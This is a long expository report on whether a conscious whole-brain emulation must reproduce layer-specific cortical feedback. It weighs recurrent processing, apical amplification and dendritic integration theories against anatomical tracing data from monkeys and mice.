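# Layer-specific cortical feedback and whether a conscious brain emulation must reproduce it

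## Cortical layers, feedback and the question for brain emulation

The neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, has six layers and many areas. Feedforward connections run from areas nearer the senses to higher ones, feedback connections run the other way, and the two kinds mostly end in different layers. According to recurrent processing theory, a prominent neuroscientific account of consciousness, sensory processing becomes conscious when neurons interact through feedback and through connections within an area. Anyone who wants to copy a brain in a computer, or to judge whether such a copy has experiences, therefore has to ask whether the layered wiring matters or only the feedback.

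Suppose a team builds a computer model of visual cortex that includes V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and a higher area that receives V1's output and sends signals back. Switching off this feedback changes activity in V1. But the team has simplified the wiring. In a living brain, most of this feedback would end near the surface of V1 and in its deepest layers, much of it on long branches that rise from cells lower down. In the model, it all arrives at the cell bodies of neurons in layer 4, the middle layer, where signals from the eyes come in. If the original brain had visual experiences, has the copy lost anything needed for them?

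Whether a conscious brain emulation must reproduce layer-specific feedback depends on what feedback contributes to experience and on the role of the cortical layers in feedback. Nobody knows the first, but neuroscientists know a good deal more about the second.

### Layers and pyramidal neurons

Anatomists number the layers from 1 at the surface to 6 at the bottom and tell them apart by the size, shape and density of their neurons. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, reports that the cortex is between 0.4 and 2.8 millimetres thick across species, and that the number and thickness of the layers also vary between areas of the same brain.

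A neuron receives signals on branches called dendrites and sends signals along an axon, which contacts other cells at synapses. Excitatory neurons make the cells they contact more likely to fire, while inhibitory neurons make cells, mostly nearby ones, less likely to fire. About 70 to 80 per cent of neocortical neurons in placental mammals are pyramidal neurons, which are excitatory and occur in every layer except layer 1. Their basal dendrites spread out around the cell body. A single apical dendrite rises towards the surface of the cortex, and in many cells it ends in a tuft of fine branches in layer 1.

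A pyramidal neuron's cell body sits in one layer, but its dendrites collect input in several. How far up they reach varies from cell to cell. In V2, the area after V1 in the monkey's visual hierarchy, cells in layers 2 and 3 and some cells in layer 5 extend their apical dendrites into layer 1. Rockland (2022) explains in *Notes on Visual Cortical Feedback and Feedforward Connections* that the apical dendrites of layer 6 cells, and of many layer 5 cells that send feedback, reach only as far as layer 3.

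Layer 1 has very few cell bodies. In mice it is about 100 micrometres thick and, according to *Layer 1 of somatosensory cortex*, all its neurons are inhibitory. Dendrites from below and axons from elsewhere fill the rest of the layer, so feedback "to layer 1" can act on pyramidal cells whose bodies lie well beneath it. In layer 4 of the primary sensory areas, many excitatory neurons are stellate cells, which have a star of dendrites and no prominent apical branch. In the simplified model, feedback arrives at the cell bodies of these neurons, so it does not reach an apical tuft.

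### One visual signal, up and back

When light falls on the retina, the signal goes first to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, and from there to layer 4 of V1. Most of this input arrives in layer 4C, where *LFP polarity changes across cortical and eccentricity in primary visual cortex* lists thalamic axons as the only long-range input, alongside local connections. Activity then passes to layers 2 and 3, whose pyramidal cells send it out of V1 to layer 4 of the next area. In V2, neurons in the deeper part of layer 3 carry it on to V4 and to MT, an area specialised for motion. The activity reaches the top of the sensory system within roughly 100 milliseconds, according to *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, and each level it reaches begins to influence the levels below.

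The return path from V2 to V1 uses other cells. These V2 neurons sit in layer 2, the upper part of layer 3, and layers 5 and 6, with the largest number in layer 6. Their axons end above layer 4 of V1, on the tufts in layer 1, and below it, in layers 5 and 6. *The Role of Cortico-Thalamo-Cortical Circuits in Language* summarizes the textbook pattern. Layers 2 and 3 send feedforward signals and layer 4 receives them, while layers 5 and 6 send feedback and layer 1 receives it.

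V1 is a slightly awkward example of this pattern because no cortical area sits below it, and its layer 4 input comes from the thalamus instead. Rockland therefore prefers V2 and the areas beyond it for a strict comparison of the two kinds of cortical connection. The pattern also has exceptions. For example, *Distinct organization of two cortico-cortical feedback pathways* reports sparse feedback even to layer 4 of mouse V1.

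Where feedback arrives on a neuron may matter because signals weaken as they spread along a dendrite. *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex* describes input to the apical dendrites in layer 1 as too distant to influence the cell body effectively by passive spread. The dendrite may compensate by generating its own electrical responses. Petro and Muckli (2017), in *The laminar integration of sensory inputs with feedback signals in human cortex*, describe the large pyramidal cells of layer 5 as having two places where inputs add up, one near the cell body for feedforward signals and one near the top of the apical dendrite for feedback. When both are active together, the cell's output can change from a single spike to a short burst. Most of the evidence for this comes from rodents, and Petro and Muckli ask for more from monkey and human tissue. If this account holds,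 feedback arriving near the top of the apical dendrite affects the cell differently from feedback arriving near the cell body, even when the same higher area sends the same signal.

### Recurrent processing theory

Lamme, in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), divides the response to an image into two phases. The first is a feedforward sweep, which takes about 10 milliseconds per level. It extracts colour, shape, motion and even faces, and prepares possible movements, all without conscious experience. The second is recurrent processing, in which higher and lower areas interact through feedback connections and neurons within an area interact through horizontal ones. Lamme takes this interaction to be the key neural ingredient of consciousness, partly because of its role in learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) summarises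 the theory as holding that recurrent processing confined to the sensory areas is necessary and sufficient for conscious perception, even before activity spreads widely enough for the person to report anything. Lamme does not mention layers, dendrites or types of pyramidal cell when he states the theory. However, he lists as an open question which aspect of recurrent processing is crucial, so the omission does not mean he considers layers irrelevant.

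### What a brain emulation is

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) took the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means running one machine's low-level functions on another. An emulation reproduces the internal causal dynamics that lead to a system's outward results, whereas a simulation reproduces only the results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would draw on the memory trace itself or report that there was none.

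Both definitions require the dynamics to match at some chosen level of detail, and whether an emulation must reproduce layer-specific feedback depends on that level. Two common neuron models, for example, differ in how they treat the location of inputs. A point neuron has no spatial extent, so all its inputs act at one place. A compartment model divides the cell into connected parts, each with its own voltage, so an input to the tuft can have a different effect from an input near the cell body.

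A network of point neurons, which have no dendrites, could closely match when each cell in a brain fires and count as an emulation at that level. Whether it would also lack experience is a separate question that the emulation literature has mostly set aside. Sandberg and Bostrom define a "mind emulation" as one detailed and correct enough to produce the phenomenal effects of a mind, but decline to examine that criterion. Zanichelli and colleagues exclude consciousness from their scope and say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. So neither the theory of consciousness nor the emulation literature specifies what wiring, if any, consciousness requires.

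Modellers still have to choose where on each cell feedback lands. In *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations*, Rimehaug, Stasik and colleagues (2023) added feedback from a higher visual area, LM, to a model of mouse V1. The model has 230,924 neurons, of which 51,978 have compartments and the rest are point neurons. They placed the feedback on the apical dendrites of excitatory cells in layers 2 and 3, on both the tufts and the basal dendrites of excitatory cells in layer 5, and on inhibitory cells in the same layers. They had no simulated LM, so they used spike trains recorded from living mice as the feedback. The model therefore specified where feedback lands, but its V1 could not influence LM in return, and on Lamme's account that two-way exchange is what matters for consciousness.

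### Three readings of the requirement

If consciousness needs feedback, someone building a brain emulation could interpret that requirement in at least three ways. The labels for them are this report's own.

On the **any-feedback reading**, any feedback that changes activity in earlier areas is enough. This is the most literal reading of Lamme's words. The model with feedback to layer 4 cell bodies satisfies it, even if all its neurons are point neurons, because V1 and the higher area affect each other.

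Under the stricter **separate-input reading**, feedback must modulate a neuron's response to feedforward input through an input of its own, which can be in any layer. The model just described does not meet this requirement. If *s* is a cell's feedforward input and *a* is its feedback, a simple point neuron fires at a rate *f*(*s* + *a*), so strong feedback has the same effect as a strong stimulus. A two-compartment neuron, with one input site for the cell body and another for the apical dendrite, can instead fire at a rate such as *f*(*s*) × (1 + *g*(*a*)), where *g*(*a*) is zero without feedback and grows with it. Feedback then scales the response to the stimulus but cannot replace it. A design could satisfy this reading with such neurons in a single sheet without layers, provided that the higher area's axons end on the apical compartments.

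Theories about single cells support this reading. Marvan, Polák and colleagues (2021), in *Apical amplification*, argue that conscious perception depends on input to the apical dendrites strengthening the response to sensory input, which the multiplication above represents in its simplest form. Taken literally, the formula is too strict. When the eyes are shut, *s* falls towards zero, and if *f*(*s*) falls with it, the cell goes quiet whatever the feedback does. Yet people can hold a picture in mind with their eyes shut. Petro and Muckli raise this difficulty themselves, noting that in working memory the sensory representation persists even though there may be nothing for feedback to amplify. A workable version of the formula would have to let feedback sustain some activity on its own.

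Neither of these designs would satisfy the **full-layer reading**, which requires feedback to start and end in the same layers and cell types as in the copied brain. The flat sheet has no layers, and it leaves out the feedback that ends in the deep layers and the inhibitory cells that receive feedback alongside the pyramidal cells. To satisfy this reading, a design would need feedback neurons in layers 2, 3, 5 and 6 of the higher area, in the right proportions, with axons that end on the right cells above and below layer 4.

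Caution is the best argument for the full-layer reading. Nobody knows which aspect of recurrent processing matters for consciousness, and a copy that keeps the whole arrangement will include it. However, regular anatomy need not have a function. Ocular dominance columns, which are bands of V1 cells that respond more strongly to one eye, are an example. Mahon notes that they are well defined in Old World monkeys and rudimentary in most New World monkeys, although the two groups see about equally well. Cortical layers may or may not be similarly unnecessary for experience.

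Each reading requires more detailed wiring than the last, but an emulation that meets the full-layer reading may still fail the separate-input one. The detailed neurons in the model that Rimehaug and colleagues used have passive dendrites, which lack the electrical responses that are supposed to make the tuft a second site of integration. An emulation could copy every layer where feedback starts and ends, but without active dendrites, the feedback could still add only weakly to each neuron's summed input.

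### Which evidence answers which question

Choosing between the readings requires several kinds of evidence. Theoretical texts can establish what accepting recurrent processing theory does and does not commit someone to, but not whether the theory is true. Anatomical tracing establishes how the brain is wired. It could prove that feedback in the simplified model goes to the wrong layers, but not whether that difference matters for experience.

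Finding out what the wiring does requires physiology. Experiments on single neurons can show that input to a cell's tuft changes its output in a way that input to the cell body does not. Recordings across the layers can show where and when activity differs between stimuli an animal detects and stimuli it misses. Both kinds of evidence come from brains with the normal layers, so neither shows that another arrangement would fail.

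Testing whether the layers are necessary for consciousness requires looking at what happens without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it is hard to show that any brain structure is necessary, because brains are redundant and reorganise after damage, and because birds, whose brains have a different anatomy, may be conscious too. Animals with disordered layers or none are therefore valuable cases, though observers have to infer their experience from behaviour. Simulations allow a cleaner comparison, because a modeller can move the feedback from one layer to another and leave everything else unchanged. However, they produce firing rates and currents, and drawing conclusions about experience from those requires further argument.

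## What theories of consciousness require of feedback

Recurrent processing theory makes feedback important but does not specify where on a neuron it should arrive. Since 2006 Lamme has restated the theory several times, a philosopher has revised it, and other researchers have located the decisive step inside single pyramidal cells. These theories differ a good deal in what someone who accepts them would have to build into an emulation, though none of the texts proposing them can establish that a theory is true.

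### What Lamme counts as recurrence

Lamme's 2006 definition covers feedback and horizontal connections together. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) collects short defences of five theories by their proponents, and the caption to Lamme's diagram there is slightly looser, mentioning horizontal connections within areas "or" feedback from higher to lower ones. If the "or" is meant literally, a single area whose neurons excite each other could be enough. The rest of Lamme's contribution suggests otherwise, since it describes higher-level neurons repeatedly exchanging signals with lower levels.

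Lamme has spent much of his career studying an image that shows what these exchanges achieve. A square patch of short lines lies on a background of lines at another angle. A V1 neuron at first responds to a line the same way whether it belongs to the square or the background, but a little later its response differs between the two. In *Is it all about distance, or time?*, part of a 2015 chapter, Lamme estimates that the information producing this change travels about 20 millimetres across the visual cortex, and he attributes the change to the interplay of horizontal and feedback connections.

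Lamme asks in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (2020) which visual functions disappear when people stop seeing something. In masking, a second image follows the first so quickly that people do not see the first. V1 neurons still respond to the angle of each line in the masked image, but the signal that separates figure from background is gone. When people merely fail to attend to an image, that signal remains.

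A 2017 experiment by Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues compared the two kinds of failure directly, using the Kanizsa figure, in which discs with missing wedges create the illusion of a shape lying on top of them. Brain recordings revealed the contrast of the discs with or without masking. Masking disrupted the signal for the illusory shape, but the attentional blink, a brief lapse after people detect an earlier target, left it intact. Lamme concludes that perceptual organisation, the grouping of features into objects and scenes, best explains the change from unconscious to conscious seeing. In 2010, he had attributed this grouping to recurrent connections.

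Mudrik and colleagues' table lists Lamme's metaphysical position as functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does and not on what it is made of. According to the same entry, the functions in question "happen to be mediated by recurrent interactions in most brains". On this wording, recurrence is the usual means of organising perception, and an emulation would need to reproduce the layers only if perception could not be organised without them.

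According to the same table, even insects may share the basic mechanisms of conscious experience. Insects have no neocortex, so a theory that includes them can hardly require six cortical layers for any experience at all. But Lamme also holds that the content of experience depends on an animal's sensory and neural architecture. A copy with simplified layers might therefore be conscious but see differently from the original. That would still be a serious failure for anyone who wants an emulation to preserve a particular person's mind.

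Lamme's 2006 paper raises the even more permissive possibility that what matters is prolonged activity in higher areas, rather than recurrent processing itself. Recurrent processing always comes with such activity, and the longer face-selective cells stay active after a masked face, the more visible the face tends to be. Lamme proposed testing this by interrupting feedback to V1 with a magnetic pulse while recording from face-selective cells in the temporal lobe. If people still saw the face whenever those cells kept firing, feedback would be only one way of prolonging activity, and an emulation could use another.

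Lamme also looked to learning to explain why recurrence produces experience. Neurons in a loop are active at the same time, which is when many synapses change their strength, and he suggests that the NMDA receptors involved might be part of the explanation. The 2025 table still lists them only as a possibility. Simultaneous activity does not by itself require layers, since two point neurons can also be active together.

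### How much recurrence is enough

Two neurons that excite each other form a recurrent circuit. If recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, this pair would seem to be conscious, which few people believe. In *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018), Lamme notes that many theories similarly seem to imply that consciousness is extremely widespread, perhaps even among lifeless objects. He asks whether we should accept this or look for "missing ingredients" that would put a lower bound on which beings and devices have experiences.

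Layer-specific wiring could in principle be such an ingredient, but Lamme's other work suggests different candidates. His 2015 definition ties conscious representations to recurrent processing that extends over space and time. He doesn't specify the required extent, but he cites two attempts to measure something like it. In one, by Faivre and Koch, people integrated the motion of images they could not see when the images were 100 milliseconds apart, but not when they were 400 milliseconds or more apart. In the other, by King and colleagues, the amount of information shared between recording sites at least 10 centimetres apart on the head helped distinguish minimally conscious patients from patients in a vegetative state.

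A distance in centimetres has no obvious equivalent in a computer, where neurons from opposite ends of a simulated brain may be stored in neighbouring memory cells. Lamme's reasoning suggests one, because he connects distance with the number of processing steps and the time they take. An emulation could reproduce both the steps and the simulated time between them. Requiring perceptual organisation would also exclude the pair of neurons, since two neurons cannot separate a figure from its background. Neither criterion includes the cortical depth at which a signal arrives.

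### Which areas must take part

Kozuch, in *A new low*, states the theory more exactly, at least for simple visual content such as colour, shape and motion. His working formulation is that such content is conscious if and only if recurrent loops between V1 and a higher area represent it. This makes recurrence essential and also specifies where it must occur. Conscious perception of motion, for example, would need a loop between V1 and the motion area, V5 (also called MT).

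The main evidence for the example is a 2001 experiment by Pascual-Leone and Walsh. A magnetic pulse over V5 usually makes people see a small moving streak of light. When the experimenters suppressed V1 about 25 milliseconds later, the streak disappeared. Kozuch interprets this as an interruption of the signal returning from V5 to V1. Critics of similar experiments object that the pulse may come early enough to disturb feedforward processing, but he sets this objection aside.

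Kozuch then considers whether the loop must include V2. V2 has denser connections with later visual areas than V1, and a late pulse over V2 can also prevent people from seeing an image. He also examines patients who may, in rare cases, have visual experiences without V1. These amendments refine the list of areas an emulation should include, but they do not specify layers, and the evidence behind them could not. A magnetic pulse disturbs a patch of cortex without targeting one layer, so when it abolishes the streak of light, researchers cannot tell whether the lost feedback mattered in layer 1, layer 5 or both.

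Tsuchiya and van Boxtel, in *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010), doubt both that recurrence is necessary and that it is sufficient. They suggest that people may consciously perceive the gist of a scene through feedforward processing alone. Lamme holds that the feedforward sweep extracts gist unconsciously, so the disagreement is partly about what people experience in a quick glimpse. If Tsuchiya and van Boxtel are right, an emulation without any feedback might still have some limited visual experience, and no arrangement of feedback could be necessary for consciousness in general.

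They also object that recurrent processing occurs in the visual cortex for objects that people cannot see. Lamme has a reply to some of these cases. In one of his group's experiments, monkeys became more reluctant to report a figure once the experimenters added more trials without one. Recurrent signals in V1 then appeared even when the monkeys reported nothing. Lamme argues that the monkeys may have seen the figure but not reported it.

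That reply does not work for every case. Tsuchiya and van Boxtel rely on perceptual suppression, in which an image in front of one eye disappears from view because of what the other eye sees. Lamme accepts in his 2020 paper that such images are truly unseen, so he would have to show that the activity is feedforward or that it is too limited to organise a scene. His own work gives some support to the first option, since he thinks fairly hardwired feedforward circuits may produce some of the visual illusions that seem to require long-range interaction. But if the activity is recurrent and does organise the scene, the theory needs another ingredient, which could be the kind of input that feedback provides.

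### Which features are essential

Researchers developed these theories by studying humans and monkeys, whose brains have recurrent loops, six layers, apical dendrites and much else in common. Applying a theory to anything else requires deciding which of these features are essential. Philosophers call this the **Specificity Problem**. A definition that includes every detail of the human brain rules out other systems merely for being different, while a very general one counts even the pair of neurons as conscious.

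One list of indicators for AI consciousness draws two from recurrent processing theory. A system meets RPT-1 if the modules that process its input use algorithmic recurrence, meaning that they repeatedly apply the same operation to their own results. It meets RPT-2 if these modules produce organised, integrated perceptual representations. The Digital Consciousness Model, a 2026 framework for weighing evidence about AI systems, also separates the theory into "pure" and "perceptual" versions.

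None of these indicators involves cortical layers. That is only weak evidence that layers are unimportant, because the indicators are meant for machines without a cortex. An emulation, by contrast, starts from a brain that has all the features in question, so its builders have to justify each one they remove.

The theory can also be given a computational or a causal-structure interpretation. On the computational interpretation, it is enough for the steps of a program to depend on each other in the right way. The causal-structure interpretation requires the physical parts of the system to affect each other in the right way, so a program that describes a loop may not be enough. An ordinary processor runs a layered network and a flat one on the same circuits, so if consciousness depends on the hardware's causal structure, adding layers to the software may not help. The three readings are therefore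 most useful to someone who already accepts that a suitable program could be conscious.

### Apical amplification

Lamme's question about which aspect of recurrence is crucial has a different answer in the theory of apical amplification. Marvan and colleagues start from the findings that stimuli people do not see activate many of the same sensory areas as stimuli they do see, and that the response to unseen stimuli is typically weaker even when the stimulus itself is the same. They infer that whatever makes a content conscious must strengthen the response to it.

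This inference is open to doubt because a stronger response might be a result of conscious perception or a by-product of attention. Another difficulty is that, according to Lamme's 2020 paper, inattention weakens visual responses but leaves perceptual organisation intact, whereas masking removes the organising signal altogether. Lamme attributes the difference between seen and unseen to what the visual cortex does with the features, while Marvan and colleagues attribute it largely to how strongly the cells signal them.

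They locate this strengthening in the layer 5 pyramidal cells with two input zones, which can fire a burst of two to four spikes within about 20 milliseconds when both zones are active. The apical zone receives context from higher sensory areas, the prefrontal cortex, the thalamus and the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. Inhibitory neurons normally suppress the apical dendrites, and a second group releases selected cells from this inhibition by silencing the first.

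On this view, the amplification that recurrence triggers inside the cell contributes to consciousness, "not recurrence per se". Marvan and colleagues add that this protects their theory from the objection that Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2018) raise in *The Unfolding Argument* to explaining consciousness by recurrent processing. Marvan and colleagues' direct evidence comes mainly from experiments in which mice detect small movements of their whiskers.

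If consciousness depends on apical amplification, it may not require a complete loop. Marvan and colleagues also count signals between the primary visual and auditory areas as apical amplification, although neither area is above the other in a hierarchy. If the mouse V1 model built by Rimehaug and colleagues had active dendrites, its one-way feedback might meet the requirement for amplification but would still fail Lamme's requirement of a two-way exchange. Lamme counts horizontal connections fully as recurrence, but they supply little of the apical input. Marvan and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of this input comes from nearby neurons.

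They also argue that amplification by apical input has to change only how strongly a cell signals its sensory feature, not which feature it signals.

Suppose that three cells, each tuned to a different feature, receive feedforward inputs of 20, 10 and 0. Adding feedback of 10 to each gives 30, 20 and 10, so the third cell now signals a feature that is not there. Doubling each response instead gives 40, 20 and 0, which preserves the proportions and leaves the third cell silent. But feedback is useful because it is selective, and selective amplification does change the proportions. Tripling only the second response gives 20, 30 and 0, so the weaker feature now appears stronger. Multiplication therefore guarantees only that feedback cannot create a response to a feature for which there is no input.

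Even that guarantee doesn't hold in imagery, hallucinations and dreams. Marvan and colleagues assume that in these states apical input makes cells fire without sensory input, a mode they call apical drive.

### Whether the two inputs must match

Jaan Aru, Talis Bachmann, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum developed dendritic integration theory around the link between the apical dendrite and the cell body of layer 5 pyramidal neurons. When the link is open, feedback arriving at the dendrite can affect the cell's output. Under general anaesthesia, signals from the senses still reach the cortex, but the link appears to close, so feedback can no longer amplify them.

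In this theory, the thalamus plays an important part in controlling the link, and the subtitle of *Dendritic integration theory* (2020) describes the theory as thalamo-cortical. The theory is meant to explain both the state of consciousness, such as being awake or anaesthetised, and its content at a given moment. The two theories are closely related. Bachmann co-wrote the founding papers of both, and Marvan and colleagues also cite the effects of anaesthesia as support for their theory.

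According to Marvan and colleagues, dendritic integration theory requires a "representational match" between the input to the apical dendrite and the input near the cell body. Their own theory requires only that both net inputs be excitatory at the same time, whatever their content.

A V1 cell might respond to a vertical edge in one small part of the visual field, while a cell in a higher area responds to faces almost anywhere. If the face cell sends feedback to the V1 cell, it is not clear in what sense the two represent the same thing. Marvan and colleagues argue that for a true match, cells in lower areas would have to take on the large receptive fields of the higher cells that send them feedback, and this does not happen. Signals from the amygdala, which may concern danger or reward, are an even less likely match for an edge.

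They also argue from how dendrites work. The apical zone adds its many inputs into a single electrical value. That value can make the cell more or less responsive, but it cannot preserve what each input represented, so a cell that receives only the total cannot compare a face with an edge.

The argument works against a match that the cell itself would have to detect, but is less effective against one built into the wiring. A face cell might have learned to send feedback only to the edge cells that are usually active when a face is present. The total apical input would then be high when feedback and feedforward signals match, even though the cell doesn't compare them. Marvan and colleagues accept something close to this when they allow that the inputs match in how often they occur together.

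In practice, both theories put similar demands on an emulation. Amplification helps only if it strengthens relevant signals, so even without a strict match, the right higher cells must influence the right lower ones. A design that sent the same feedback to every apical dendrite would have the separate input but lose most of its selectivity. For this purpose, copying which cells connect may matter more than copying the depth at which they connect.

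### Whether feedback must modulate to avoid runaway activity

Marvan and colleagues give another reason to think that feedback should amplify activity rather than drive it. In a loop, a lower area excites a higher one, which excites the lower one again. If each stage can activate the next without outside help, activity may grow out of control. They argue that this danger is removed if, in at least one stage, the returning signal can only strengthen a response to input from outside the loop.

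Two small models make it possible to check this. Let *F* be the sensory input to a lower area, *r*₁ the activity of that area and *r*₂ the activity of a higher one. The higher area responds in proportion to the lower, so *r*₂ = *b* × *r*₁. If feedback adds to the input with strength *w*, then *r*₁ = *F* + *w* × *r*₂. Substituting one equation into the other gives

*r*₁ = *F* / (1 − *wb*).

The product *wb* is the strength of the whole loop. At 0.5 the loop doubles the response to any stimulus, and at 0.9 it multiplies it by ten. As *wb* approaches 1, the response grows without limit. Above 1, each trip round the loop returns more activity than it received, so a tiny disturbance can start the growth even in darkness. Additive feedback is stable as long as *wb* stays below 1.

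Now let feedback multiply the response, with strength *g*, so that *r*₁ = *F* × (1 + *g* × *r*₂). The result is

*r*₁ = *F* / (1 − *gbF*).

Without input, the lower area is silent, however strong the connections are. But feedback that only amplifies can still be unstable, because *F* now appears in the denominator as well and activity grows without limit as *gbF* approaches 1. A loop that is stable with a faint stimulus can therefore become unstable with a strong one.

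Limiting the amplification removes it. The table compares an additive loop with *wb* = 0.5, a multiplying loop with *gb* = 0.01, and the same multiplying loop when feedback can at most double the response. The values are steady levels of *r*₁ in arbitrary units.

| Sensory input *F* | Additive feedback | Multiplying feedback, no limit | Multiplying feedback, at most double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
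| 20 | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 | 180 | 900 | 180 |
| 100 | 200 | no steady level | 200 |

Real cells may have such a limit. If amplification only turns one spike into a burst of two to four, it can increase a cell's output at most fourfold. Marvan and colleagues also stress that inhibitory neurons must restrain apical amplification because of the "ever-present danger of over-amplification". Their account therefore relies on inhibition as well as on the difference between driving and modulating.

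Limits and inhibition can also keep an additive loop stable, but they may not stop it from sustaining itself at its maximum level after the stimulus has gone. A strictly multiplying loop cannot do this, because its activity ends with the input. The argument therefore supports modulation as a protection against activity without an external cause, but gives much less support to the idea that a loop needs modulatory feedback to be stable.

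A loop with that protection becomes inactive when its input stops, so it could not by itself sustain the visual memory found in experiments that Lamme cites. People saw an array of objects that then disappeared. A cue during the gap before the next array let them recognise which object had changed, so a detailed trace must have outlasted the image. To hold that trace, the loop would need help from some additive feedback, a slowly fading input or a switch to apical drive. An emulation designed only to avoid runaway activity might lose this kind of memory, which Lamme regards as evidence of rich experience.

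### Which reading each theory supports

Lamme's texts support the any-feedback reading, with a qualification. He states that recurrent processing between visual areas may be sufficient for experience, and neither the 2020 paper nor the 2025 statement adds a requirement about layers, dendrites or separate inputs. One can infer that an emulation with feedback to the cell bodies of layer 4 would be conscious, but he has not written this. The later emphasis on perceptual organisation makes the any-feedback reading too generous, because feedback could change activity in V1 without helping to separate figures from backgrounds. Someone who follows Lamme should check whether the emulation's V1 neurons come to respond differently to the same line when it belongs to a figure, and whether that difference disappears without feedback. Kozuch's version also requires the loop to include the right areas.

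Apical amplification theory fits the separate-input reading much better. Marvan and colleagues state that amplification through apical dendrites provides mechanisms necessary for full human perceptual experience, and they reject the point neuron as a model of cells with these dendrites. They place the mechanism in layer 5 cells with tufts in layer 1, but suspect that some cells in layers 2 and 3 have it too. They do not discuss a brain emulation without layers whose neurons have two input sites. Because the theory depends on the two inputs being separate, such an emulation would seem to meet the theory's requirements, provided it also kept the selective inhibition and some way for apical input to drive cells during imagery.

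Dendritic integration theory supports the same reading but adds requirements. An emulation would need a link that can open and close between the two parts of the cell, and probably a thalamus to control it. If the theory requires contents to match, the feedback must also be specific to what each cell represents. Even a perfect copy of the cortical layers would fail the link requirement if the link were permanently closed, but a network without layers might pass if its link worked.

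None of these authors directly supports the full-layer reading. The two cellular theories describe where the mechanism is in a mammalian brain, but showing that it could not be elsewhere requires a further argument. One such argument would be that the layers help the dendrites in a way that a flat design cannot easily copy, for example by bringing the right axons and inhibitory cells to the right part of each neuron. Whether they do depends on how precisely feedback connections follow the layers in real brains.

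## Anatomical tracing of where feedback starts and ends

Anatomists trace connections between cortical areas mainly by injecting substances that neurons carry along their axons. After several decades of this work, they agree on a general pattern for feedback, but it is less strict than textbook diagrams show, and parts of it differ between monkeys and mice.

### How researchers trace a connection

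An anterograde tracer moves from the cell body to the end of the axon. If an anatomist injects it into V2 and finds labelled axons in layer 1 of V1, feedback from V2 reaches that layer. Axon endings at the injection site take up a retrograde tracer, which travels back to their cell bodies, so an injection into V1 marks the V2 neurons that send feedback there.

Retrograde injections usually fill the full depth of the cortex, so they show which layer a feedback neuron is in but not which layer its axon ends in. Anterograde tracers show the layer an axon reaches without identifying the cell it contacts. An axon in layer 1 might end on the tuft of a layer 2 cell, the tuft of a layer 5 cell or an inhibitory neuron. Anatomists have often assumed that synapses form wherever axons and dendrites overlap most, which is known as Peters' rule.

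Optogenetic circuit mapping can test that assumption. Researchers use a virus to make neurons in one area produce a protein that lets light activate their axons. They cut a slice of living tissue from another area, record from a single neuron and move a laser over that neuron in a grid. If a flash produces a current in the cell, axons from the first area have working synapses on it near that spot. Drugs stop impulses from travelling along the axons, so the light activates only the endings beneath it. The method can locate synapses to within about 60 micrometres. It underestimates input to the tuft, because the electrode is at the cell body and signals from the tuft weaken before they reach it.

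### From a textbook rule to a measurement

*Anatomy of hierarchy* (Markov, Vezoli and colleagues, 2013) recounts how the rule developed. Early studies of the visual cortex found that connections running forwards from V1 start mostly above layer 4 and end in it, while connections running back start mostly in the deep layers and end outside layer 4. In 1979 Rockland and Pandya compared this pattern with the input from the thalamus, which also ends in layer 4. By analogy, connections that end in layer 4 would carry sensory signals onwards, and those that avoid it would be feedback.

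In 1991 Felleman and Van Essen used reports from hundreds of earlier studies to arrange the visual areas of the macaque in a hierarchy. They treated a connection as feedforward if its endings were densest in layer 4, as feedback if it ended mainly in the upper and deep layers, and as lateral if it ended fairly evenly in all layers. Their scheme recorded which of two areas was higher but not by how much. A later analysis found that about 150,000 hierarchies fitted the data equally well.

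This way of classifying connections is partly circular. If anatomists call a connection feedback because it avoids layer 4, they cannot then claim to have discovered that feedback avoids layer 4. For the early visual areas, other evidence establishes the direction. V1 receives the main input from the eyes, and neurons in later areas respond to larger parts of the visual field, so the connection from V2 to V1 runs down the hierarchy regardless of which layers it uses. In the frontal lobe, the direction is often much less obvious.

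Markov and colleagues replaced the categories with a number. They injected retrograde tracers into eleven areas of the macaque cortex and counted the labelled neurons in each area that projected there. Their index, SLN, is the share of these neurons that lie above layer 4:

SLN = neurons above layer 4 / (neurons above layer 4 + neurons below layer 4).

If an injection labels 80 neurons above layer 4 of some area and 20 below, SLN is 80/100, or 0.8, which is a feedforward profile. With 20 above and 80 below, it would be 0.2, a feedback profile. SLN measures only where a connection starts, so two connections with an SLN of 0.2 could end in completely different layers. The table gives some of Markov and colleagues' SLN values as percentages, with the distance between the areas through the white matter.

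| Connection | Direction | Share of neurons above layer 4 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 to V4 | Feedforward | 98% | 14.8 mm |
| V1 to V2 | Feedforward | 74% | 9.3 mm |
| V2 to V1 | Feedback | 42% | 9.3 mm |
| V4 to V1 | Feedback | 30% | 14.8 mm |
| MT to V1 | Feedback | 17% | 12.5 mm |
| TEO (temporal lobe) to V1 | Feedback | 10% | 14.9 mm |
| V3 to V1 | Feedback | 7% | 4.5 mm |

The connection from V2 to V1, the standard example of feedback, starts from almost as many neurons above layer 4 as below it. Feedback from more distant areas generally relies more on the deep layers. V3 is an exception, because it is the closest of these areas to V1 but has the smallest share of its feedback neurons above layer 4. Across the seven areas with the most consistent hierarchy, these shares form a continuum with no gap between feedforward and feedback. They are spread fairly evenly, apart from a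 large group of feedback connections below 10 per cent.

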